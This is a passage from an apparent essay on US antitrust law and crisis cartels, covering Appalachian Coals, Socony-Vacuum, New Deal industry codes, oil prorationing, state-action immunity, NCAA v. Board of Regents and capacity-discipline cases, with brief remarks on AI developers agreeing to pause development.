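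The second half of that distinction is sound. The coal agency had not sold any coal, while the oil companies had been buying gasoline for months. The first half, that the agency's effect on prices was incidental, is harder to accept. Its officers were going to set one schedule of prices for 137 producers, and the lower court had found that the producers specifically intended to end competition among themselves. Justices Roberts and McReynolds, who dissented in *Socony*, saw no difference between the two plans. McReynolds had also dissented in 1933, but in that case he wanted the coal agency stopped.

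Most scholars have agreed with the dissenters that the cases conflict, though they usually think the coal decision was the mistake. *How and Why the Per Se Rule Against Price-Fixing Went Wrong* (Kimmel 2006) collects several such views. William Kovacic and Carl Shapiro called *Appalachian Coals* "a Depression-era aberration", and Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook thought the Depression had shaken the justices' faith in competition. On this view, *Socony* overruled the earlier case in effect, though not expressly.

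Kimmel, an economist at the Department of Justice who was writing in a personal capacity, disagrees. The argument starts from the fact that mines produce coal in different sizes. Suppose that half of what each mine digs is large lumps and half is small pieces, and that one mine has an order for ten wagons of lumps while another has an order for ten wagons of small pieces. Each must dig twenty wagons to fill its order, which leaves it with ten that nobody ordered. An agency that held both orders could tell each mine to dig only ten wagons and fill half of each order. The customers would get the same coal, with none left over. With 137 mines and thousands of orders, the mix of sizes customers wanted would be fairly steady, and the agency could match it to what the mines produced.

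If that was the agency's purpose, its price-setting was part of a real joint business. Kimmel compares it with *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule to organisations that sold licences to the music of thousands of composers for a single fee. The composers had fixed a price "in the literal sense", but the licence was also a useful new product. Kimmel thinks the justices had always first asked whether an agreement was a genuine attempt to save costs, and had refused to hear excuses only after deciding that it was plain price-fixing.

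Kimmel adds that the agency could not have raised prices in any case. Kimmel calculates that competitors' unused capacity in the area was almost twice what the members mined, so competitors could have replaced all of the members' coal if the members had charged too much.

This is a better defence of the 1933 ruling than Hughes gave, but it has gaps. In the example, the twenty unordered wagons disappear from the market, and the people who used to buy them cheaply must pay more. Kimmel accepts that some bargain buyers might lose but sees this as a result of reducing waste. The producers could perhaps have exchanged unwanted sizes while still setting their own prices. Kimmel replies that swapping coal of many sizes and qualities among 137 firms would have been too cumbersome, and that the industry had suffered from the problem for years without solving it that way. The calculation of spare capacity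 also leaves out the agencies that other coalfields were planning.

Even if Kimmel is right, crisis cartels gain very little legal support from Appalachian Coals. On that reading, the coal agency was lawful because it reduced the cost of selling coal, and it would have been just as lawful in a boom. Firms that only agree to cut output until prices recover offer no such saving, however badly their industry is doing.

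### The change in politics

A third explanation is that the government's attitude to cartels changed between the two decisions. Hughes announced the coal ruling nine days after Franklin Roosevelt became President, when a quarter of American workers were unemployed and many politicians blamed low prices for the slump. Within months, Congress had passed the Recovery Act and the government was helping industries to set prices. Kirat and Marty (2020) describe how the administration later abandoned this approach and returned to firm enforcement of the Sherman Act. The subtitle of legal scholar Daniel Crane's history of the *Socony* case, "Hot Oil and Antitrust in the Two New Deals", reflects this change.

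The antitrust enforcers and the Supreme Court's membership had also changed by the time of *Socony*. Robert Jackson ran the Antitrust Division from January 1937 to March 1938, which Pate, in *Robert H. Jackson at the Antitrust Division*, calls an important period for antitrust law and industrial policy. His successor, Thurman Arnold, greatly expanded enforcement, and both men were named on the government's side in *Socony*. Roosevelt had appointed four of the five justices in the majority, including Douglas, since *Appalachian Coals*.

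Politics helps explain the timing and forceful language of *Socony*, but the rule was not new. In *United States v. Trenton Potteries* (1927), well before the New Deal, the Supreme Court had refused to let makers of bathroom pottery defend their fixed prices as reasonable. According to Kovacic, the Court first used the term "per se" for price-fixing agreements in *Socony*. *Appalachian Coals* seems more out of line with the cases before and after it than *Socony* does.

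### What is left of Appalachian Coals

The Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Appalachian Coals*, and judges still cite it occasionally. OpenJurist's *Opinions Mentioning Appalachian Coals Inc* lists many later federal opinions, including a 1997 appeals court ruling on a Japanese paper company. Citing the case does not mean accepting hard times as an excuse. For example, *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) was about the intent that prosecutors must prove, and the Supreme Court quoted Hughes there on the Sherman Act's broad and adaptable wording.

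To rely on *Appalachian Coals* today, a company would need facts close to the original: a joint business that lowers costs, no limit on what members produce, and strong competitors outside the agreement. Later rulings have made even the first of these harder to use. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Supreme Court quoted *Socony* when it rejected doctors' claims that their agreed maximum fees benefited competition. Kimmel thinks the Court misread *Socony*.

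US enforcers reject any distress defence. In its 2011 contribution to the OECD's discussion of crisis cartels, the United States said that a downturn changes neither the legal standard nor the penalties, and that the country had learned from the Depression not to relax its antitrust laws in bad times. A firm that cannot afford its fine may get a lower one, but this depends on the firm's own finances, not the state of its industry.

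## Output limits backed by government in the United States

The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* could show only that federal officials had known about their buying programmes and encouraged them. Other American producers of the period had much firmer government backing. The President signed industry codes that restricted output, state officials set how much oil each well could pump, and California let raisin growers sell only 30% of their crop freely. The Supreme Court struck down the industry codes but upheld the oil and raisin limits. For the codes and in later cases, legality depended largely on whether a public body had decided on the limit itself or merely approved the producers' decision.

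### How an industry got its code

President Roosevelt believed that excessive competition had caused the Depression by pushing down prices and wages, leaving workers with less to spend. In June 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act. *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (Cole and Ohanian, 2004) describes the Act as allowing businesses to collude in return for higher wages and collective bargaining.

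To get this permission, an industry needed a "code of fair competition", which its trade association usually drafted. The National Recovery Administration (NRA), a new federal agency, held hearings and negotiated changes. The President could approve the code or, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted, prescribe one on his own initiative. An approved code bound every firm in the industry, including those that had opposed it. The antitrust exemption also covered anything firms did to comply with a code, according to the text reprinted in the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *New Deal Legislation*.

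The President was supposed to reject codes that promoted monopoly, but officials had little time to check. *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008) reports that more than 700 applications arrived in the first six weeks. By 1934 the codes covered over 500 industries and nearly 80% of private jobs outside farming.

Over 400 codes required firms to file their prices with an industry body called a code authority and to give notice of any change. Some of these codes made a firm wait before cutting its price, which gave its rivals time to persuade it not to. Other codes restricted quantity directly. Steelmakers could not start building new blast furnaces. The pencil code capped each producer's share of sales and allotted no share for capacity built later.

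The cotton textile code, the first that Roosevelt approved, let a mill run its spindles and looms for at most two 40-hour shifts a week. The mill owners' association had spent years urging its members to shorten their hours, but some always refused, and the code made the limit compulsory. The official collection *Codes of Fair Competition* lists further temporary cuts that the NRA later approved for parts of the industry, including producers of carded yarn and wide bed sheeting.

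A limit on hours affects some mills more than others. Suppose one mill has modern looms and enough orders to run them 120 hours a week, while another has old looms and runs them for 60. A cap of 80 hours cuts the modern mill's output by a third and leaves the old one free to expand. The cap also gives every idle loom a value, because its owner can use it to produce more without breaking the limit. Such a cap therefore does nothing to get the worst machinery scrapped, which is supposed to be the main benefit of an agreed capacity reduction.

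### Why firms stopped complying

The government enforced the codes, so in principle the firms didn't have to punish one another. Each day of a violation could bring a fine of up to $500, up to six months in prison, or both. Roosevelt's officials relied more on the Blue Eagle, an emblem that complying firms could display in their windows and on their products. The government asked shoppers to buy only from firms that had it. Henry Ford refused to sign the car industry's code, and Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Maine announced they would stop buying Ford products.

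Taylor and Klein use a simple condition to explain when a firm obeys its code:

θ₁B + θ₂F ≥ G + γ

On the left, B is the business a firm loses if it loses its Blue Eagle, F is the loss from a fine or prison sentence, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their respective probabilities. On the right, G is the extra profit from undercutting rivals, and γ is what the firm saves by ignoring the code's wage and other requirements.

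Suppose, using invented numbers, that cheating gains a firm $5,000 ($3,000 in extra profit and $2,000 in saved wages), while losing the Blue Eagle would cost it $20,000. If the firm expects a 30% chance of losing the emblem and ignores the small risk of a fine, its expected loss is $6,000, so it complies. If it then sees rivals cheat without consequence and lowers its estimate to 10%, its expected loss falls to $2,000, so it cheats too, and other firms learn from its example.

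Taylor and Klein think this is largely what happened in early 1934. The NRA's Compliance Division had about 1,400 staff in 54 offices, but local officials could only investigate and persuade. The most the head office could do was withdraw a firm's Blue Eagle emblem and refer the case to the Department of Justice or the FTC. Public enthusiasm for the emblem was also fading. By that spring, less than a year after the act passed, many firms were ignoring their codes.

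### Schechter Poultry

The Schechter brothers ran a poultry slaughterhouse business in New York. A federal jury convicted them on eighteen counts of violating the Live Poultry Code and one count of conspiracy (*A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. US*, 1935). The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the convictions in May 1935.

One ground for the U.S. Supreme Court's decision was that Congress had given away its power to make law. A legislature may leave details to officials, but it must first set a standard for them. The act let industries propose whatever rules they thought would improve their trade, and let the President turn those proposals into criminal law with almost no guidance about which to accept. The Court contrasted this with an agency that applies established legal principles to particular cases. The other ground was that the Schechters sold their chickens locally, so the wages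 they paid and their sales practices affected interstate commerce too indirectly for Congress to regulate.

*Schechter* did not bar Congress from ever exempting a cartel from antitrust law. Congress could still have written the limits itself or given an agency clear standards for setting them. Later courts have let Congress regulate far more of local business and have rarely struck down a statute for delegating too much power, so *Schechter* is now less of an obstacle to a federal output limit than it was in 1935.

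Some of the collusion continued after the exemption ended. Between June 1935 and May 1936, Interior Secretary Harold Ickes received identical bids from steel companies on 257 occasions. Ickes ordered German steel instead, but Roosevelt cancelled the contract under pressure from the steel companies and their workers' union. Cole and Ohanian report that the attorney general declined to prosecute. Under the rule in *Socony*, the lost exemption would not have been a defence, but the rule had little effect while nobody brought a case.

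### What the codes did to output

Cole and Ohanian wanted to know why the American economy was still depressed in 1939. They built a mathematical model in which firms in some industries may collude only if they first agree on wages with their workers. They applied these rules to manufacturing, soft coal and oil, which made up 32% of the economy. They chose the workers' bargaining power so that wages in these industries would settle 20% above normal. They then compared the model's path with that of a fully competitive economy. The table shows output as a percentage of its normal trend.

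| Year | Actual output | Model with competition | Model with New Deal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 64 | 87 | 77 |
| 1936 | 75 | 97 | 86 |
| 1939 | 73 | 99 | 87 |

In "New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression", Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian conclude that New Deal cartelization policies account for about 60% of the gap between actual output and trend. For 1939 the share is closer to half, since output is 13% below trend in their model and was 27% below trend in the real economy.

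Those figures don't isolate the effect of output limits. They run to 1939, by which time the codes had ended but a new labour law had strengthened unions. In the model, collusion also lowers output much less than the wage bargain attached to it. When half the economy is cartelised, long-run output is 6% or 7% lower than under competition if workers have no bargaining power, and about 25% lower if they have a lot. So the paper is stronger evidence against the New Deal's combination of cartels and high wages than against crisis cartels in general.

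Other economists reject even the conclusion about the New Deal. Gauti Eggertsson argued in *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (2012) that cartels and unions could raise output in 1933, when interest rates were near zero and prices had been falling. People who expect higher prices next year have more reason to spend this year, and the central bank can't encourage spending by cutting rates that are already near zero. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, answers with Christopher Hanes's finding that the unusual wage increases followed the codes and the growth of unions, not changes in expected prices. Hanes's finding explains the wages better than Eggertsson's argument does, but it doesn't settle whether higher expected prices also increased spending. By 2009 the question had become political. The Levy Institute, an economics research centre, challenged Cole and Ohanian's paper in a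 policy brief when Americans were debating whether President Obama should imitate the New Deal.

Comparing industries can help isolate the effect of the codes. Soft-coal producers agreed on a code, but hard-coal producers failed to. Between February 1933 and June 1936, the price of soft coal rose 18% relative to consumer services, while that of hard coal fell 16%. This is consistent with codes raising prices, but hard coal was mainly a household heating fuel and was losing customers to oil, which may explain some of the difference.

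Taylor (2007), in *Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance*, followed 66 industries month by month and found that output grew significantly more slowly while the codes were in force. The largest reductions came in industries whose codes limited new capacity, set production quotas or made firms file data with a central body, though data filing stopped helping to restrict output after the breakdown of spring 1934. Industries chose their own clauses, however, so those that adopted quotas may have been the ones best able to collude. Schuldt and Taylor (2018), in *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance*, give this explanation some support, finding that industries that had a trade association before the codes were better at cutting output or raising prices.

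Cement allows a more direct test because it is expensive to transport, so a plant competes mainly with its neighbours. A competing plant can charge more when its nearest rival has high costs. Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth (2013), in *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration*, compared plant records from 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935. Before the codes, a plant's price rose with its nearest neighbour's costs, but in 1935 it no longer did, as one would expect if the plants had stopped competing. More than half of 1935 came after *Schechter*, so in this industry too the collusion may have outlasted the law that allowed it.

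The effect on jobs is less clear than the effect on competition. Before industries had their own codes, Roosevelt asked employers to sign a temporary "blanket code" that shortened the working week. According to the Cato Institute, Taylor estimates that this created 1.34 million jobs by dividing the work among more people, and that the industry codes then destroyed almost as many. In a later book, *Deconstructing the Monolith*, Taylor argues that historians shouldn't treat the act as one uniform policy. There is good evidence that many codes restrained competition for some months, but much weaker evidence on how far that restraint, rather than higher wages, held back the recovery.

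### Oil quotas and the prevention of waste

Oil producers had an argument for limiting output that the cotton mills did not. Under American property law, oil belonged to whoever brought it to the surface. If several landowners had wells into the same reservoir, each had to pump quickly or lose the oil to the neighbours. Rapid pumping wasted the natural pressure that pushes oil towards the wells, leaving much of the oil in the ground.

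Suppose two owners share a reservoir of 100 million barrels. They recover 60 million if both pump slowly, and 35 million if both pump as fast as they can. A limit on daily output could then leave more oil for everyone, including buyers, over the life of the field, whereas an ordinary cartel helps its members only by reducing supply.

Drillers discovered the East Texas field in October 1930, and by the following summer it was producing roughly a third of the oil the country needed. The price of crude fell from about a dollar a barrel to as little as 10 cents. The Texas Railroad Commission, the elected body that regulated oil, ordered producers to cut back, but a federal court found in 1931 that its real aim was to raise prices, which Texas law did not then allow. The governor sent the National Guard to shut the wells. The Supreme Court later ruled that he had exceeded his powers, but by then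 the Texas legislature had authorised the commission to limit production to market demand.

Neighbouring Oklahoma already had such a law, which the Champlin Refining Company challenged. In *Champlin Refining Co. v. Corporation Commission* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld Oklahoma's limits as a legitimate way to prevent waste. It accepted that the state's orders had neither the purpose nor the effect of fixing prices, and treated oil production as a local activity that a state could regulate. The Court decided the case under the Constitution and did not consider whether the Sherman Act would have allowed private companies to agree on the same quotas.

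Under prorationing, as the oil industry calls this system, state officials estimated how much oil buyers would take in the coming month, subtracted the output of small wells exempt from the limits, and divided the rest among the other wells. The physical argument supports limiting each reservoir to the rate that preserves its pressure. A statewide total based on what buyers will take at the current price also prevents a surplus that would lower the price. In the early 1960s, many Texas wells were allowed to produce only about a hundred days' worth of oil a year. Because the state held back its best wells while small, expensive ones ran freely, prorationing raised the cost of producing oil even as it reduced physical waste.

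Each state could control only its own producers, and some of them pumped more than the limits allowed and sold this "hot oil" to buyers in other states. The Recovery Act let the President ban these shipments, but in January 1935 the Supreme Court struck that provision down because Congress had given no standard for using it. In February, Congress itself banned interstate shipment of oil produced in breach of state law by passing the Connally Hot Oil Act, and federal officers helped enforce the limits that states set.

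Six oil states also signed an interstate compact, to which Congress consented in August 1935. The compact disclaimed any purpose of "stabilizing or fixing the price" and gave nobody the power to set quotas for the states. Members exchanged information and recommended conservation laws, while the federal Bureau of Mines published monthly forecasts of demand that each state could use. This kept output in the large producing states roughly coordinated, but the compact could not force a member to limit production. Illinois, for example, was a member and still had no production limits when new fields boomed there in the late 1930s. After World War II, the main supply outside these controls came from abroad, and in 1959 President Eisenhower imposed compulsory quotas on imported oil.

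### California's raisins

California's Agricultural Prorate Act of 1933 let farmers ask the state to restrict sales of their crop. At least ten producers had to petition a state commission, which held a public hearing. If the commission agreed, the state's director of agriculture chose a committee from the growers' nominees. The committee drafted a programme, which the commission could change before approving it. The programme then needed the consent of 65% of the growers, who together had to own at least 51% of the land used for the crop. After that it applied to everyone, and selling outside it was a crime.

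Under the programme for the 1940 raisin crop, a grower with ten tons of good raisins could sell three through ordinary channels. Another five went into a "stabilisation pool", which the committee sold gradually and generally not below the market price, and two went into a surplus pool for by-products and similar uses. The area under the programme grew almost all the raisins eaten in the United States and shipped at least 90% of them out of California, so consumers outside the state paid for a policy they had no vote on.

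A grower and packer named Brown sued state officials to stop the programme. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a unanimous Supreme Court assumed that the same plan would have violated the Sherman Act if private individuals had organised it. But Chief Justice Stone found no sign in the act's words or history that Congress meant to stop a state from restricting competition as an act of government. The growers had proposed and voted for the programme, but the state had adopted it and enforced it with criminal penalties. The decision established state-action immunity, which protects restraints imposed by a state, or by private parties acting under clear state policy and active state supervision.

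Stone added that a state cannot make people immune from the Sherman Act simply by "authorizing them to violate it, or by declaring that their action is lawful". California could run a raisin programme, but it could not pass a law letting raisin packers fix prices among themselves.

Antitrust immunity also does not protect against other constitutional claims. The federal government later ran its own raisin reserve, and one season it required growers to set aside 47% of their crop. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it took this way.

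### How closely a state must supervise

*Parker* left open how much a state must do when private firms still make the important choices. The Supreme Court answered that question in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). California required wine producers and wholesalers to file price schedules and forbade wholesalers to sell below the filed prices. The state charged Midcal, a wholesaler, with selling 27 cases of Gallo wine for less.

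The *Midcal* test requires a state to have clearly expressed a policy of restricting competition and to actively supervise the private conduct. California met the first requirement because its legislature had plainly decided to control wine prices. It failed the second because producers set the prices and the state enforced them without checking whether they were reasonable. The Court held that a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" could not protect a private price-fixing arrangement from antitrust law.

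Many of the recovery codes would probably have failed this test for the same reason, but an exemption from Congress protected them instead. The raisin programme had a better case, because a state commission had held hearings and could revise the growers' draft.

*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) extended the requirement of state supervision to a state agency controlled by members of the profession it regulated. The dental board was formally a state agency, but six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. After dentists complained about teeth whitening by people without a dental licence, mostly about the low prices, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering such people to stop. The FTC sued, and the board argued that it needed no state supervision because it was a state agency.

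The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. If people active in a market control the body that regulates it, someone else in the state government must supervise them. The supervisor must actually review the substance of decisions, not just the procedure, must have the power to veto or change them, and must not participate in the same market. Justice Alito, dissenting, objected that states had used boards of practising professionals since the nineteenth century and that courts would struggle to decide when members of an industry controlled one. This is a real drawback of the ruling, since some boards need specialist knowledge. The ruling still makes it much harder for a state to give an industry official authority and leave it to set its own limits.

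### Asking for a limit and agreeing on one

The raisin growers could safely ask California to restrict their sales because antitrust law protects such requests. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued railways that had campaigned together for laws against heavy trucks. The Supreme Court ruled for the railways even though they wanted to weaken a competitor and had secretly used supposedly independent groups to spread their message. It held that the Sherman Act regulates business, not politics, and that legislators need to hear from people with a financial interest in a law. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended the protection to joint lobbying of executive officials.

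The protection covers the request and the effects of whatever the government does in response. Suppose three producers write a joint letter asking Congress to cap their industry's output at 80% of last year's. The letter is lawful even if they mainly want higher prices, and if Congress passes the cap, they may obey it. But if they also promise one another to cut output by 20% while Congress considers the bill, that promise is a private agreement that the pending bill doesn't protect. The same rules apply to AI companies that lobby together for bills to limit AI development.

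A political aim doesn't exempt the private agreement from antitrust law either. The companies that stopped importing lubricants into Puerto Rico could lawfully have lobbied together against the environmental fee, but they withheld supply to pressure the legislature. Lobbying also loses its protection if it is a sham, as when a firm files baseless objections only because the proceedings will delay a competitor.

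In practice, the legal risk comes from competitors' meetings. To discuss a proposed law, they may have to discuss what it would cost them, and a plaintiff can try to use those conversations as evidence of a side agreement. Each company can reduce the risk by sending its cost estimate to the government or an outside adviser instead of to its competitors.

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

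Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, offers one way under federal law for competitors to make agreements and still have an antitrust defence. It allows "voluntary agreements" between companies to help provide for the national defence, which is now defined to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Before the companies can start this process, the President or a delegated official must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparations for it. The government can then bring the companies together to draft an agreement. A federal official chairs the meetings and keeps a full transcript. Before the agreement takes effect, the sponsoring official must certify in writing that it is necessary. The Attorney General must also consult the FTC chair and find that no option less harmful to competition,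 including acting without a voluntary agreement, could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The Attorney General and the FTC chair then monitor how the companies carry out the agreement, which expires after at most five years unless the officials renew their findings.

A company that follows these rules gets a defence to civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal and state law, but it can still be sued. It must prove that it complied with the statute and its regulations, and that it acted while developing the agreement or within the agreement's terms. Private side deals between companies are therefore not protected. The defence also fails if the other side shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

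Officials have mainly used Section 708 to organise additional supply. Under the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, for example, shipping companies plan together how to provide vessels and other transport to the military in an emergency. The section does not expressly forbid an agreement to produce less, but the Attorney General would have more difficulty making the required finding for such an agreement. If the government could already order the cut itself, the Attorney General would have to explain why the companies needed an agreement.

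## How US courts now treat agreements to limit quantity

Competitors who limit output without that kind of government backing face the ordinary rules of Section 1, which treat an agreed quantity like an agreed price. Judge Easterbrook explained in *Boston Market Corporation v. Mountainaire Farms, Inc* (2025), a case about chicken producers, that the two have the same effect. In the earlier example of five plants, the owners would sell 40 units at a price of 60 whether they agreed on the price or the quantity. If the law banned only agreements on price, they could get the same result by agreeing on quantity.

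### College football on television

The Supreme Court's main statement on output limits is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs most American college sport, had restricted televised football since 1951 because it feared that fans would watch at home instead of buying tickets. The University of Pennsylvania tried to defy the first restrictions, but gave in after the NCAA declared it a member in bad standing and the four colleges due to play there that year refused to come.

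The plan for 1982 to 1985 capped the total number of televised games and let no team appear more than six times in two years. ABC and CBS each agreed to pay at least $131.75 million over the four years. The fees colleges received had little to do with what viewers wanted. On one weekend in 1981, more than 200 stations showed Oklahoma play Southern California, both top-five teams, and four stations showed The Citadel play Appalachian State, yet all four colleges received the same amount.

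A group of colleges with big football programmes then negotiated a contract with NBC that offered them more appearances and more money. The NCAA threatened penalties in football and other sports for any college that took part, and the universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued.

The colleges that sued the NCAA won by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that judges ordinarily condemn both price-fixing and output limits under the per se rule, because such agreements are very likely to harm competition. But he applied the rule of reason here, since in college sport some agreement between competitors is "essential if the product is to be available at all". Colleges must agree, for example, on the size of the field and on who may play. Stevens gave no weight to the NCAA's nonprofit status, and added that good motives do not make an anticompetitive agreement lawful.

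The NCAA still lost under the rule of reason. It argued that it had no market power, because advertisers could switch to other programmes. Stevens disagreed on the facts, but also held that a "naked restriction on price or output" needs a justification even if nobody has proved market power. The NCAA offered three:

- It compared the plan to the joint music licence in *Broadcast Music*. But that licence had increased the amount of music sold, whereas the plan reduced the number of games shown, and colleges still sold their games one by one.
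- It said the plan protected ticket sales. The trial court had found no evidence that television still hurt attendance, and the networks were showing football during all the hours when colleges played. Stevens also rejected the argument in principle, quoting an earlier ruling against engineers who had banned competitive bidding: a defendant cannot rely on the assumption "that competition itself is unreasonable".
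- It said the plan kept teams evenly matched. Stevens accepted the aim, but the plan did not limit what a college could spend on football, and college basketball had stayed balanced without one. Even contests are supposed to attract more viewers, yet the trial court had found that people would watch more football if the controls ended.

Some scholars think the Court should not have considered these justifications. Meese (2022) argues that the exception for sports leagues contradicts basic antitrust principles, but accepts that some agreements between competitors can correct market failures. The exception seems too broad. Stevens considered the justifications for the cap on broadcasts because football needs common rules of play, even though it does not need the cap. The Court has since refused to extend the exception further. When the NCAA asked for very deferential review of its limits on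 athletes' compensation, the Court, in an opinion by Gorsuch (2021), applied the ordinary rule of reason.

### How a court identifies a naked limit

Lawyers call a restraint "naked" if all it does is limit competition, and "ancillary" if it supports some useful joint activity. If three glassmakers each agreed to shut one furnace until prices recovered, the restraint would be naked. If two glassmakers built a shared furnace that used a cheaper process neither could afford alone, an agreement to close their old furnaces so that the new one had enough orders would be ancillary.

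A court first looks at what the companies agreed to do. Both agreements restrict quantity directly, so the per se rule may apply to both. The court then looks for any joint activity apart from the restriction. The first agreement includes none, so its limit is a naked restraint, and under *Socony* the companies cannot defend it by pointing to their losses.

The second agreement includes a real joint business, so the court must decide whether the closures plausibly help that business. Judges ask what the companies could reasonably have believed when they made the agreement. The new furnace might well be worth building only if its orders are guaranteed. If the two companies also agreed to limit their output of mirrors, which the furnace does not make, that promise would be naked even though the joint business was genuine. Calling an arrangement a joint venture also does not help if it only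 sells its members' goods at an agreed price.

Judges are also more likely to examine an unfamiliar type of agreement in full, under the rule of reason, because they reserve the per se rule for practices that experience has shown to have almost no benefits. Stevens wrote in a footnote that there is often "no bright line" between the two tests.

An agreed capacity reduction in a distressed industry would normally fail at the second step, because the companies run no business together. The savings from closing the least efficient plants come from the capacity reduction itself, and under *Socony* the companies would have difficulty using them as a justification.

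### The sulfuric acid shutdowns

The per se rule did not apply to one set of plant closures. Noranda and Falconbridge, two Canadian mining companies under common control, smelted copper and nickel. Smelting gives off sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and Canadian rules required the companies to capture it and turn it into sulfuric acid. Eastern Canada had too few buyers for the acid, which was expensive to store and hard to dispose of, so a smelter that could not sell enough of it might have to stop making metal.

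The United States had many buyers of sulfuric acid, but American chemical companies already supplied them with acid made from sulfur, often in old plants. In 1985 a consultant advised Noranda to find producers willing to "shut or throttle down" their plants and resell its acid. The consultant advised against winning customers by cutting prices, partly because American producers might then seek import duties on acid sold too cheaply. Noranda's sales company called the recommended approach "displacement by agreement", according to the trial judge's account of the evidence (Coar 2010, *In re Sulfuric Acid Antitrust Litigation*). It offered the acid for less than the Americans spent making their own. One producer, PVS, closed plants in Ohio and Michigan and contracted to buy about 100,000 tons a year from Noranda.

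Companies that bought acid sued, saying that the shutdowns were meant to cut supply and raise prices. Almost nine years later, shortly before trial, a new judge decided that the rule of reason would apply. The buyers refused to go to trial on that basis and appealed.

The plaintiffs in *In re Sulfuric Acid Antitrust Litigation* lost in December 2012. Posner (2012) accepted that the shutdown agreements were "a form of price fixing" but thought they might have helped a cheap new supplier enter the market. If the American plants had kept running, the extra acid might have pushed the price too low to cover the cost of shipping acid from Canada. Suppliers may also lawfully ask a distributor not to sell a competing product, and here the competing product was acid the distributor made itself.

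The outcome depends on what would have happened without the agreements. Suppose American plants make 100 tons, the Canadians bring in 60, and the Americans close plants that made 50. Buyers now have 110 tons. The buyers' lawyers would compare this with the 160 tons available if the Canadians had come and no plant had closed, which makes the agreements look like a cartel. Posner compared it with the 100 tons available if the Canadians had stayed away. He added that many American plants could not have competed with the Canadian acid for long, so the agreements may only have made them close slightly sooner.

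He distinguished *Socony* on the same ground. The oil companies in that case aimed only to raise prices, whereas the Canadians aimed to enter a market, which he thought would lower prices. Prices did fall significantly after the two Canadian companies formed a joint venture with the American chemical company DuPont in 1998.

The evidence that the Canadians needed the shutdowns is weaker than Posner suggested. He quoted an American producer's complaint that the Canadians were taking customers by cutting prices by at least $10 to $15 a ton, and Noranda also sold directly to some American users. The consultant had recommended shutdowns partly because a similar move by DuPont had helped "to preserve the existing price structure". Posner did not discuss that advice, which a jury could have weighed under the rule of reason. The buyers gave up their trial, so no court decided whether the agreements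 were lawful.

In *Federal Appeals Court Reaffirms Flexible Legal Standard for Restraints in Competitor Collaborations* (2013), the law firm Jones Day welcomed the ruling as guidance for companies that want to work with competitors. The ruling offers less guidance to an industry that has too many plants. Posner stressed that he had never come across a similar case, with a product the sellers could not avoid making and a risk of import duties. If established steelmakers pay a rival to close and then sell the same steel for more, no cheaper new supplier replaces the lost output.

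### When companies cut capacity at the same time

The NCAA had published its plan and Noranda had signed contracts, but companies often cut capacity at about the same time with no written agreement. Each may be reacting to the same fall in demand, or even following its rivals' cuts, which is legal if it decides alone. Plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement therefore need what courts call "plus factors" as well as parallel cuts. JD Supra's *Minnesota Court Grants in Part and Denies in Part Motion to Dismiss*, about a sugar case, describes these as circumstances that tend to exclude an independent explanation.

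If AI developers formally agreed to pause development, a plaintiff would find it easy to prove the agreement. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the commitments, notices and checks that would make a pause work would also supply the proof.

At the start of a case, plaintiffs only have to allege facts that make an agreement plausible. On August 31, 2026, a federal judge in New Mexico let most of a lawsuit against eight American shale oil producers go ahead on that basis. The plaintiffs say the companies held back drilling to raise the price of oil and fuel. MLex's *Shale oil companies fail to dismiss US price-fixing case* (2026) quotes the judge as reasoning that the companies' output had fallen in relative terms and that the plaintiffs had added allegations about "market structure, communications, common ownership, and anomalous output decisions".

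The alleged communications are unusually specific. According to the BOE Report (2024), the FTC said that Scott Sheffield, then head of the producer Pioneer, had tried to align production in Texas and New Mexico with the oil exporters' group OPEC through texts, WhatsApp conversations and meetings. The judge has not found that anyone conspired. He dismissed the Sherman Act claim against one producer, Expand Energy. PYMNTS's *US Shale Producers Must Face Oil Price-Fixing Claims, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that he has yet to decide whether his court has jurisdiction over Pioneer, Hess and Hess's chief executive.

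After the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, plaintiffs must show enough evidence for a jury to find an agreement. In *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2023), passengers accused four US airlines of agreeing to limit the growth of domestic capacity between 2009 and 2015. American and Southwest settled. Delta and United openly practised what the industry called "capacity discipline", which United described as "perfectly rational Economics 101" (Skift, 2023). Each said it had chosen the practice independently in response to the financial crisis, weak demand and expensive fuel.

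The passengers replied that restraint raises profits only if rivals join in, since an airline that cuts flights alone loses customers to the others. Judge Kollar-Kotelly found "a fair amount of circumstantial evidence", according to Courthouse News (2023), and refused to end the case. The passengers' argument is strongest for the years of recovery, when the recession no longer explained the restraint. It does not prove an agreement, because with only a few large airlines, each might have held back because it expected the others to do the same. In September 2025 the judge refused to let Delta and United appeal immediately, as MLex reported in *United, Delta denied quick appeal in US price-fixing case over domestic airfare* (2025).

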